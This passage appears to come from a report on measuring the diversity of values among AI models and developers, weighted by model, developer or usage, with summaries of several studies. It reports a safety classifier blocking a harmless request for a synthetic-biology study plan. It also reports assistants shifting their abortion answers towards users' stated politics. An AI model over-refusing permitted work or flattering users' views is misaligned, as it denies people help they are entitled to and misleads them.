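Samples of equal size can still give an unfair comparison of within-model diversity. Wright and colleagues point out that a few hundred claims may include every claim a narrow model produces but miss many of a broad model's rarer ones, so the comparison understates the difference between them. They therefore estimate how complete each sample is from the number of claims that appear only once or twice, and cut every sample down to the same level of completeness.

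The choice of models often creates more uncertainty in Q than the choice of questions. Bootstrapping the models works badly for Q because it can draw the same model twice, which adds a distance of zero. With six models, this would lower the average Q from 0.317 to 0.264. Schaeffer and colleagues instead use the jackknife, which leaves out one model at a time. In the example, Q is 0.344 without one of A's models, 0.304 without one of B's and 0.144 without C's. The resulting standard error is 0.16, which is eight times the one from the questions and would not shrink if more questions were added.

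If the six models are a sample from a larger market, 0.16 is a rough estimate of the sampling error, and probably too low, because A's four models are not independent draws. If the six are the whole market, the choice of models adds no sampling error, and the jackknife instead shows how much the market's diversity depends on each model.

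## Counting each model or each developer

The scores above gave each of the six models equal weight, so developer A's four models made up two-thirds of the total weight. An analyst could instead give each developer an equal share and divide it among that developer's models. Each model's answers would still be counted separately, but A's four models would have a weight of 1/12 each, and the single models from B and C would have 1/3 each.

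The argument for counting each model is that users choose between models, and models from one company can have different values. For example, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral Large had scores that were far apart in the European survey comparison, so someone who switched from the first to the second would probably have encountered different opinions.

The argument for counting developers is that each one sets the defaults for all its models and can change them together. If A rewrote its guidelines on assisted dying, four of the six models could soon give different answers. Companies also decide how many models to sell mostly for commercial reasons, and offering one model in three sizes doesn't add two more sets of values to the market.

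### Near-copies and mergers

When each developer has equal weight, Q (the expected distance between two random draws) is 0.408 and the effective number is 1.69, compared with 1.46 when each model has equal weight. The increase comes from C, the outlier, whose weight doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

The table shows how each effective number responds to three changes. Each near-copy is at a distance of 0.1 from its developer's other models and as far from other developers' models as the original is. In the takeover, no model changes its answers.

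| Market | Equal weight per model | Equal weight per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original six models | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| A adds one near-copy | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| C adds three near-copies | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| A buys B | 1.46 | 1.74 |

A's near-copy lowers the model count, as before, but C's three near-copies raise it to 1.80, even though users gain almost nothing from them. The developer count barely changes in either case.

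The developer count makes the takeover look like a gain in diversity, even though the deal puts five of the six models under one management. With two developers instead of three, C's weight grows from 1/3 to 1/2, and the score rises to 1.74. The score from the model count doesn't change. Neither score reflects the loss of an independent decision-maker, because both measure only how far apart the answers are.

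### Whether models from one developer share values

The choice between the two counts matters most when a developer's models resemble one another. In the example, two models from the same developer are 0.1 apart on average, and two from different developers are 0.57 apart. If those averages were equal, knowing a model's developer would not help predict its values, and there would be little reason to group models by developer.

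*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both kinds of difference. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 then wrote user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model has to choose between doing the task as instructed and looking after the business. The models also rewrote each request so that the user leaned heavily towards one value or the other.

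This produced over 300,000 distinct scenarios, which the researchers put to twelve models: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour). An automated process then matched each model's actual response to a point on the scale. The disagreement among a set of models M on scenario x is

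D(x, M) = max SD(scores of the models in M)

where SD is the standard deviation and the maximum is over the two values. The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three points apart. That is the distance between a neutral response and one that extremely favours the value. Over 220,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced marked divergence across most of the twelve.

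The researchers then identified the values that most distinguished each model from the others and sorted the results into 26 categories. For most values, models from the same developer resembled each other. Claude models stressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini models emotional depth. But models did not group clearly by developer on business effectiveness, personal growth or social equity. Some of these values appeared 4.5 times as often in one model as in another. The researchers suspect that developers focus less on such values in training.

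Models from one developer also disagreed with each other in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the number of scenarios above the threshold for each set of models, after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

| Models compared | Scenarios with high disagreement |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |
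| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |

These counts show that models from the same developer can differ, but not whether they differ less than unrelated models. Two models reach the threshold whenever they are three points apart, but twelve reach it only when they split broadly, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The study also gives no count for a pair from different developers, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. It does report a moderate correlation between the values expressed by Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, and between those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but almost no correlation between those of Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

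One reason models from the same developer differ is that its written guidelines don't settle every case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues sampled 1,000 scenarios on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed, and had three models judge the responses against OpenAI's published guidelines. In 17.9% of the scenarios, the judges found by majority vote that all five responses complied. For example, the guidelines allowed different responses to a user in a dangerous area who asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

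### How the choice of models shapes the evidence

Ten of the twelve models came from two developers, so the study's measure of disagreement depends on how many models each developer has in the sample. Suppose one developer's models score 5 on a value and all the others score 1. If the developer is Anthropic, with five models, the standard deviation is 1.97 and the scenario passes the threshold. If it is xAI, with one model, the standard deviation is 1.11 and the scenario doesn't pass. In both cases one developer differs from the other three by four points, and weighting developers equally would give a standard deviation of 1.73.

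This affects the finding that developers have distinct values, which the researchers based on the 43,960 scenarios that passed the threshold. Scenarios that divide the Claude or OpenAI models as a group from the rest are more likely to pass, so the differences between developers are probably smaller across all the scenarios.

The choice of models also affects which ones look unusual. The study calls a response an outlier if it differs by at least four points from the responses of at least nine of the other eleven models. A position shared by all five Claude models can't be an outlier, because only seven other models could differ from it. Grok 4, the only model from its developer in the study, was one of the two most frequent outliers. The other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose responses count as outliers only if they differ from those of at least two of the other four Claude models, as well as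 most models from other developers. Its frequent outliers are therefore good evidence that models from one developer can have different values.

Other studies include so few models per developer that the developer's influence is hard to isolate. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from 17 developers, with two models each from Meta and Mistral and one from each of the others. If Grok differs from Gemini in such a study, the difference could be typical of the two companies' models or specific to the two models tested.

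Their method was closer to ordinary use than a survey is. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer probably felt about the person. To compare the models, they averaged these ratings over the figures associated with each of 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

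Both the language of the prompt and the developer's region affected which figures the models favoured. Western models were more favourable to figures associated with minority groups, equality and human rights, while Russian models were more favourable to those associated with nationalisation and traditional morality. The widest contrast that Buyl and colleagues illustrate is between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and US models prompted in English. The US models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. That comparison combines the effects of language and country, so neither accounts for the whole gap.

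Differences within a country were also significant. Among US models prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures and Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The five US developers therefore formed roughly two groups on this test, which counting companies would not show. In China, Alibaba's model favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's favoured those associated with centralised planning. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the groupings may have changed. The researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences.

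Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used a better set of models for this purpose, with 32 models from six developers and at least four from each. They gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, converted the responses into embeddings, and averaged the distance between each pair of models' responses across all prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same developer, compared with about five expected by chance. Two other ways of comparing the responses gave counts of 17 and 14.

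The developers also appear to be converging, since later models were closer on average to other developers' models. However, the prompts came from tests of mathematics, general knowledge, coding and similar skills. As models improve, more of them answer correctly, so their responses become more similar whatever their values. The study therefore supports the idea that developers leave a recognisable mark on their models, but it is weak evidence that the models' values are converging.

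A better approach would split the variation in models' values into parts due to country, developer, model version and chance. Researchers have split the variation in other model outputs in similar ways. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models score the same texts for qualities such as integrity. On average, differences between texts accounted for 34.4% of the variation in scores, and consistent differences between providers accounted for 33.4%. The other 32.2% combined noise with differences between models that varied from text to text. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separated developers' effects on the benchmark scores of 809 models from industry-wide progress and the peculiarities of individual models.

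None of the value studies above makes such a split. It would require several developers in each country, several current models from each developer, and repeated answers from each model. Without repeated answers, noise would look like a difference between models from the same developer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise by querying each model with ten random seeds, and sensitivity to wording by using 30 versions of the prompt, before comparing models. Applying the same checks to several models from each developer would show how much of their disagreement is real rather than a result of noise or prompt wording.

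### Adaptations, products and successive versions

Some models have more than one developer. A company can download another developer's open model, train it further and release it under its own name. For example, Buyl and colleagues list Vikhr Nemo 12B as a Russian model, but its name suggests it is an adaptation of Mistral Nemo, from the French developer Mistral.

Treating every such company as a separate developer brings back the problem of near-copies. Suppose B's model is open, and three new companies release light adaptations of it, each at a distance of 0.1 from the original and from one another. If all six companies get equal weight, the effective number falls from 1.69 to 1.43, because B and its adaptations now hold four-sixths of the weight. If the adaptations instead share B's weight, it is 1.71. Grouping the adaptations with B makes more sense for a measure of values, unless further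 training has moved them well away from the original.

The case for grouping is weaker when the concern is who controls the models. B can't change all four at once, because it can't alter copies that other companies have already downloaded. Each company that adapts the model can revise its own version, even if it has so far left B's values almost unchanged.

When a tutoring company adds its own system prompt to one of developer A's models, it decides some of what pupils hear, but A can still replace the model or restrict its use. The tutor is a separate deployed model, but if A supplies hundreds of such products, giving each one equal weight would let A dominate the score. Dividing A's share of the weight among them avoids this while still counting their differences.

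Even deployed models from the same developer can behave differently for reasons other than training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute many of the biology disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet to a safety classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus. In one case, the classifier blocked a harmless request for a plan for studying synthetic biology. Users experience this as a difference between the models, so a measure of deployed models should include it, but it doesn't show that the trained models have different values.

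Successive versions complicate both counts. The five Claude models in the study run from Claude 3 Opus to the Claude 4 models, so the 20,790 scenarios on which they differ partly reflect how Anthropic's models changed over time. The 9,245 on which the two Claude 4 models differ are better evidence of the choice available within one generation. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The most similar pair among Qiao and colleagues' 32 models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released more than two years apart. An analyst measuring current choice should list only the models available on a given date, and compare versions separately to measure change.

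Developers that train their models separately may still learn from much the same material. Qiao and colleagues prove a limit on how different two models can be in that case:

average difference in behaviour ≤ η + √(κ₁ε₁/2) + √(κ₂ε₂/2)

The difference in behaviour on a prompt is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. On the right, η is the same kind of difference between the response patterns the two models were trained to reproduce. Each ε measures how far a model is from reproducing its pattern, and each κ is the largest factor by which any kind of prompt is more common in use than in training. If η is 0.05, both ε are 0.01 and both κ are 2, the average difference can't exceed 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25.

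Two developers with similar training targets will therefore produce similar models if both train them well, even with different architectures. A developer that trains its model on a rival's outputs moves its target towards the rival's, which lowers the limit on how much the two models can differ. This is only an upper limit, so different targets can still produce similar models. The result also can't explain the convergence that Qiao and colleagues observed, because they had no access to what the developers had trained on. In practice, distances measured from the models' answers already reflect any shared training, so Q needs no further correction for it.

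### Diversity of values and diversity of who decides

Two developers whose models give identical answers still make decisions separately. Either could change its model next year, and a user who disliked the change could switch to the other developer's model. If the two merged, users would lose that protection, but Q would not immediately change. This is a reason to count developers even where their models have the same values. For a related reason, Buyl and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on preventing monopolies and oligopolies, to preserve the diversity of views they found.

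Counting companies doesn't show who has influence inside each one. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, where systems produce or can be steered towards diverse outputs, from procedural pluralism, where the people affected have authority over how developers build, test and revise them. A company could offer models with ten political outlooks without letting anyone outside the company choose those outlooks. In one of Mushkani's cases, local participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. Researchers then used majority votes between pairs of images to train an image model. Evaluators preferred its images to the original model's but were neutral in many comparisons. Mushkani warns that some neutral answers may express real disagreement, which a forced choice would hide.

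The AI Pluralism Index attempts to measure this kind of influence. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) defines AI pluralism as the degree to which affected people can shape a system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index gives equal weight to participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. It credits only practices with public evidence, such as a consultation that records what the developer did with each proposal, and gives no credit for a general feedback form. Each developer's score is the average of its systems' scores.

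In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20, while Mistral, Google DeepMind and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17. These scores exclude indicators for which the researchers found no evidence either way. They had evidence on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If that coverage were the same in all four areas, OpenAI's score would range from about 0.13 if every unknown counted as zero to 0.73 if every unknown counted as one. Anthropic's would range from about 0.06 to 0.78. Because these ranges overlap so much, the ranking is weak evidence of which company gives outsiders more influence.

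Better evidence would narrow those ranges, but the index still wouldn't measure value diversity. Ten developers could all consult the public carefully and choose the same defaults, and ten secretive companies could choose very different ones. The index also scores each developer separately, so it doesn't capture mergers. An analyst can account for them by reporting the number of independently controlled developers beside the value score. When A buys B, that number falls from three to two, while the developer-weighted score rises from 1.69 to 1.74.

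## Weighting models by how much people use them

Counting models or developers gives a product with ten thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million. Weighting each model by its exposure share instead measures what people encounter.

The argument for weighting models by use is that values few users encounter add little to what the public hears. Suppose ten million people use chatbots, and every chatbot changes the mind of one user in a thousand about a coming referendum. A model with half the users changes 5,000 minds, while a model with 1% of them changes 100. If the two models sway users in opposite directions, the small one gives anyone who looks for it an alternative, but it offsets little of the large one's effect.

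In the six-model market, suppose that A's leading model handles 50% of conversations and its other three handle 10%, 5% and 5%. B's model has 25% and C's has 5%. With the same distances as before, the pairs among A's models contribute 0.01125 to the weighted sum, the A-B pairs 0.0525, the A-C pairs 0.028 and the B-C pair 0.00875. The total is 0.1005, and each pair can come up in either order, so

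Q = 2 × 0.1005 = 0.201

and the effective number is 1/(1 − 0.201) = 1.25.

| Weighting | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight | Q | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per model | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.317 | 1.46 |
| Equal per developer | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.408 | 1.69 |
| By use | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.201 | 1.25 |

Each model's answers are the same in every row, and only the weights change. Most of the change in diversity comes from C, the outlier, whose weight falls from a third in the second row to a twentieth in the third. If the distances are rates of disagreement, two random conversations give different answers 20% of the time, compared with 41% for two draws that weight each developer equally.

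The usage shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 3,300 for models and 5,550 for developers, equivalent to 3.0 models or 1.8 developers with equal shares. Most published figures use only shares, because this requires no data on values. They still give an upper limit on value diversity, because accounting for similarity between models can only lower the effective number. A market with 3.0 effective models therefore can't score above 3.0 on values.

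### What the usage figures count

Surveys are the most direct way to find out which models people use. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Zou recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2% of them and Gemini for 25.4%, followed by Claude (7.0%), Copilot (4.1%) and Grok (1.8%). Meta AI, DeepSeek and Perplexity each had less than 1%.

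The top two shares alone put the HHI above 4,000, so the market is less diverse than one with 2.5 equal assistants. With all eight shares, the effective number of assistants is 2.4. This may overstate the diversity of models, since two assistants can run on the same one. Microsoft has built products on OpenAI's models, and if all of Copilot's answers came from them, the effective number would fall to 2.2.

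The survey also shows that the effective number depends heavily on how use is defined. Zou defines someone's main assistant as the one that handles most of their tasks. But 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month, 77.4% had used Gemini, and about a third had used each of Copilot and Claude. The eight rates add up to 292%, so respondents had used 2.9 assistants on average. If every assistant a person had used that month counted equally, the effective number would be 5.1, more than twice the figure for main assistants.

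A second kind of data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers and other users to many companies' models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of 1,149 from each model provider's share of activity there on 20 July 2026. This HHI is equivalent to 8.7 providers with equal shares, or somewhat fewer, because the calculation leaves out the squared shares of small providers that OpenRouter reports only as a group. The largest provider had 19% of activity.

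OpenRouter's users don't represent the public well. Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66% of its activity, while DeepSeek, the only Chinese assistant in Zou's results, was the main assistant for 0.6% of respondents. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it because its user base and choice of models were limited, and its figures were skewed towards models that are not available through an API elsewhere. The weights also depend on the unit of use. Counting tokens favours models that process long documents, while counting requests gives a one-line question the same weight as a review of a whole contract.

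Longpre and colleagues analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many results they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses. The concentration of downloads fell steeply after 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance, and began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained ground.

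For models released in the year to August 2025, the shares of the ten most downloaded developers imply an HHI between about 460 and 570, equivalent to 18 to 22 developers with equal shares. This is weak evidence about the diversity of values, for three reasons. Only about a fifth of 2025 downloads were of text-generation models, and many of the rest were of image generators or text classifiers. The leading "developer", with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other organisations' models to run on ordinary computers. A single download may also serve either one hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

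Other figures are less closely tied to use. Akimitsu also reports a developer-level index of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares, but it is based on Epoch AI's count of frontier models produced by each organisation. A developer that releases ten models nobody adopts therefore lowers the apparent concentration. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted investments, partnerships and other business ties in public documents. Their result for AI models is equivalent to 27.6 companies with equal shares, and they expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

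| What the shares count | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users' main assistants | June 2026 | about 4,100 | 2.4 assistants |
| Activity on OpenRouter | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | at most 8.7 providers |
| Downloads of recent open models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 460–570 | 18–22 developers |
| Frontier models produced | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 developers |
| Reported business ties over models | November 2022 to October 2026 | 360 | 27.6 companies |

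The first row is the most relevant to a study of what the public hears, although it covers only one country. Using the fourth row as evidence about users would overstate the number of assistants they choose between by a factor of eight.

The gap between the first two rows fits an argument that Vipra and Korinek made in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving each additional user costs little, so the largest developers can spread their costs over the most users. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, and competition among less capable models to be intense. Three years later, the US consumer market was concentrated but not a monopoly, with a clear leader and a strong second.

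### Joining usage to measured values

Few studies of models' values use any of these figures. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, weights its three models equally and states that its averages do not account for how often people use AI.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) comes closest to combining the two. It gave 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and recorded which requests each model refused. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a user's choice of model considerably affected how often they were refused.

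Martorell and colleagues also tested whether refusals depended on the nationalities involved. In some requests, the user came from the US or one of its allies and the target from China or one of its allies, and in others the sides were reversed. For requests to make the target lose power without any gain to the user, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the US side. Weighting each model by its share of OpenRouter requests over 30 days reduced this difference to 16%. For requests to take power for oneself, the weighting reduced the difference from 12% to 10%.

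Weighting by use changed little, although it could have changed a lot because the weights were so uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna received 40% of the OpenRouter requests to the tested models, so it had 40% of the weight. The 24 weighted models were equivalent to only 5.3 equally weighted ones. The weighted results were also more statistically significant, but that isn't evidence of a stronger bias, because the two tests allowed for different kinds of uncertainty. The weighted test allowed only for uncertainty about the prompts, while the unweighted test also treated the models as a sample from a larger group.

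The study measures the average bias that users encounter, not diversity. A market where every model is mildly biased in one direction can have the same average as one where a few models are strongly biased in the opposite direction from the rest. No published study appears to have weighted the distances between models' values by use and combined them into a score.

Martorell and colleagues already have most of the data needed for a rough usage-weighted score. A researcher could define the distance between two models as the share of requests that one refuses and the other helps with, weight the models by their usage shares, and calculate Q. Each model answered each request only once, so random variation in the answers would inflate the distances. The score would also cover only OpenRouter's users and one kind of request.

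Researchers studying the public would first ask a representative sample which assistant they used for matters where values come up, such as personal advice, politics, health and family disputes, and how often. They would also need to know which version each person used. About a third of ChatGPT's users in Zou's survey had a paid plan, so testing only the model that subscribers get could misrepresent the answers most users receive. The researchers would then put the same questions to those versions several times each, through the products themselves, and calculate Q for each topic using that topic's usage shares.

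The resulting interval should reflect both the sample of people and the sample of questions. Sampling error in the shares probably matters less than how use is defined. ChatGPT's share in Zou's survey has a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, which hardly affects the effective number, but counting all the assistants people used in the past month, instead of only their main one, more than doubles it.

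### What society hears and what one person hears

Exposure weights describe the population as a whole, which can hear many views even if each person hears only one. Someone who uses a single assistant encounters no diversity between models, however varied the market is, so any variety they encounter comes from changes in that assistant's answers.

An analyst can separate the two levels by splitting the usage-weighted Q into a part within users and a part between them:

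Within-user = average over users of Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ uⱼ dᵢⱼ

Between-user = Q − Within-user

Here uᵢ is the share of one user's conversations that goes to model i, and dᵢⱼ is the same distance as in Q. The weights in Q are these shares averaged over all users. The within-user part is the expected difference between two answers that the same person receives. The table applies the split to the six-model market. In the middle row, the users who spread their conversations across models do so in proportion to the market shares, and the others choose models in a way that keeps those shares the same.

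| How people use the six models | Within-user | Between-user | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model | 0 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 43% spread their conversations, the rest use one model | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.201 |
| Everyone spreads their conversations | 0.201 | 0 | 0.201 |

Market shares can't distinguish between these cases. In the first, neighbours might get opposing advice on whether to report a colleague's drinking, and neither would know that a different answer was available. In the last, everyone gets the same mixture of advice.

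Using a second assistant adds little variety if it resembles the first. For someone who sends 80% of their questions to A's leading model and 20% to another of A's models, the expected difference between two of their answers is only 0.032. It rises to 0.096 if the 20% goes to B's model instead, and to 0.256 if it goes to C's. The last figure is higher than the expected difference between two random conversations in the whole market.

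The 43% in the table is the share of users in Zou's survey who named different main assistants for at least two kinds of task. Four in five had tried a second assistant. Among people who mainly used Claude, 51% divided their tasks between assistants, compared with 38% of those who mainly used Gemini.

The 43% figure probably overstates how many people consult more than one assistant on questions involving values. A programmer who codes with Claude and asks ChatGPT about her marriage uses two assistants but gets marriage advice from only one. To measure within-user diversity, a survey would have to ask whether people take the same kind of question to more than one assistant. People who join online panels may also experiment with software more than others do, and weighting by age and education wouldn't correct for that.

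A single product can also give different users different answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one provider may serve speakers of English, Spanish and French under the same brand, and that people can't compare their answers with those in a language they don't use. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that answers also depend on the user's stated politics. It tested assistants in conversations about abortion in which the user gradually revealed a political identity, and scored each reply on a scale with a midpoint of 5, where lower scores favoured more restriction. Most assistants moved towards the user's position, and did so more readily for liberals than for conservatives. Claude stayed at the midpoint for three messages, then moved to 2.97 for strongly conservative users in the last. Grok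 argued against strongly liberal users, reaching 3.49.

Treating an assistant as one model with one set of answers misses how its answers vary by language and type of user. An analyst can capture this variation by giving each combination of assistant, language and type of user its own row in the distance table, weighted by its share of conversations. This requires a much larger test and a usage share for each combination, and nobody has yet published those shares.

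### When users sort themselves by politics

This section has so far treated the models' values as fixed while people choose among them. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how those choices could change the values. If people with different politics prefer different models, and developers train each model on feedback from its own users, the models' values will diverge. The growing difference may then attract more like-minded users to each model.

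Some evidence suggests that people sort themselves this way. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. Across the experiment, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before.

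Users sort themselves by politics more strongly when chatbots are designed to differ politically. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

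To test whether feedback can make models diverge, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated users' preferences, which came from OpinionQA survey data. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% Republicans, and for the other the proportions were reversed. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 40.9% of the time for a small Qwen model, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

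The researchers chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, so these percentages are not forecasts. The simulation also removed disagreement within each party, so every simulated Democrat preferred whichever answer was most popular among Democrats. Gentler training reduced the differences to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Some of the difference is also due to chance, because two copies can end up giving different answers even when they learn from the same people. In a single-run experiment with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. The second figure gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes.

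The researchers then simulated the full loop with 5,000 users and four models, all with positions on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In each round, users tend to choose models close to their own position, and each model then moves:

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the model's position, f is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back to the centre. With the study's standard values of 0.05 for η and 0.01 for λ, a model at −0.05 whose users average −0.3 moves to −0.062. If its audience stayed the same, it would keep moving until the two forces balanced at

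z = ηf/(η + λ)

which is −0.25. Raising λ to 0.05 would stop it at −0.15.

However, as the model moves left, it loses users on the right, so f also moves left. Small initial differences grew over the simulation's 100 rounds, and the models mostly kept their original order. The differences largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled feedback between the models or gave every model the same pooled feedback.

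The standard simulation assumes that users respond strongly to political fit, near the top of the range that the experiment supports. Only some of the plausible values in that range led to growing differences. Nobody has shown that users notice and respond to the differences that feedback creates, and the simulation doesn't model any company's actual training. Fewer than 9% of users in Zou's survey have Claude or Grok, the two systems with reported partisan gaps, as their main assistant. For now, most American liberals and conservatives probably share the same two assistants.

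If sorting did take hold, the distances between models would grow, and Q would rise. But the increase would come from differences between users, because each person would settle on a model whose answers matched their views and use the others less. Reporting only the total would present this fragmentation as a gain in diversity.

A developer could instead keep a politically mixed audience by tailoring answers to each user. When Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral on feedback labelled with the user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of questions. The same training changed only 3% to 4% of Qwen's answers. Tailoring would not change the distances between models' default answers, so a test that doesn't mention the user's politics would not detect it.

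### Precedents in media regulation

Regulators have faced the same choice of weights with newspapers and broadcasters. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced a Diversity Index to help it decide which kinds of media outlet one company could own in the same city. The index adapted the HHI to measure diversity of viewpoints. The FCC first weighted television, newspapers, radio and the internet by how much people relied on each for local news. It then divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets.

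A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The judges saw no good reason to weight each medium by use but treat all outlets within it as equal. In New York, the method gave a community college's television station more weight than the New York Times. The court sent the ownership limits back to the FCC to justify or change.

An index of AI assistants could make the same mistake. If it weighted the eight assistants in Zou's survey equally, the effective number of assistants would be 8 instead of 2.4, and Perplexity, the main assistant of 0.5% of users, would count as much as ChatGPT.

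The economist Andrea Prat proposed a different measure, attention share, in *Media Power* (2018). A news source's attention share is the fraction of each person's news attention that goes to it, averaged over the population. Someone who gets all their news from one channel counts fully toward that channel's share, while someone who follows five sources equally counts one fifth toward each.

Attention share differs from a share of messages because every person has the same weight. Suppose one programmer sends 910 messages a month to C's model, and nine other people each send 10 to A's. C has 91% of the messages but only 10% of the attention share. Attention share is more relevant to how AI might influence an election, since the programmer has only one vote. Prat's approach also treats television, newspapers and other sources as competing for the same attention, so an assistant that dominates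 its own market may have a small share of what people hear about politics.

### What exposure weights leave out

One point in favour of the FCC's approach is that people can switch to an outlet they don't currently use. Weighting by exposure assigns little value to that option. If C withdrew its model and its users moved to A's leading one, the effective number would fall from 1.25 to 1.16 with usage weights, and from 1.46 to 1.17 with equal weights per model. The usage-weighted drop is less than a third as large, even though dissatisfied users of the other five models would have lost their only distinctive alternative.

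Mitic and colleagues instead judge the set of available models by how well it fits users' own values, whether or not anyone uses the models that fit. In their data, autonomy won none of its comparisons with other values in GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. A model that favoured autonomy would improve the set by their measure as soon as it launched, but it would barely change an exposure-weighted score until people adopted it.

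The better approach depends partly on how easily people can switch models. A low share may mean that users tried a model and disliked it, or that they never heard of it. Zou points out that assistants accumulate conversation histories, preferences and files, which make them harder to leave. A list of available models therefore overstates the value of an alternative to someone who would have to abandon three years of history to use it.

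Usage shares can also change much faster than models' values. If 10% of all conversations moved from A's leading model to C's, the effective number would rise from 1.25 to 1.44, with no change in how any model answers. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together went from 40–60% of open-model downloads to a marginal share within a few years. Conversely, an assistant may keep its users while its developer replaces the model behind it. A usage-weighted score therefore needs a date for both the shares and the answers. When a score changes, an analyst can recalculate the new one with the old shares to find how much of the change came from the models.

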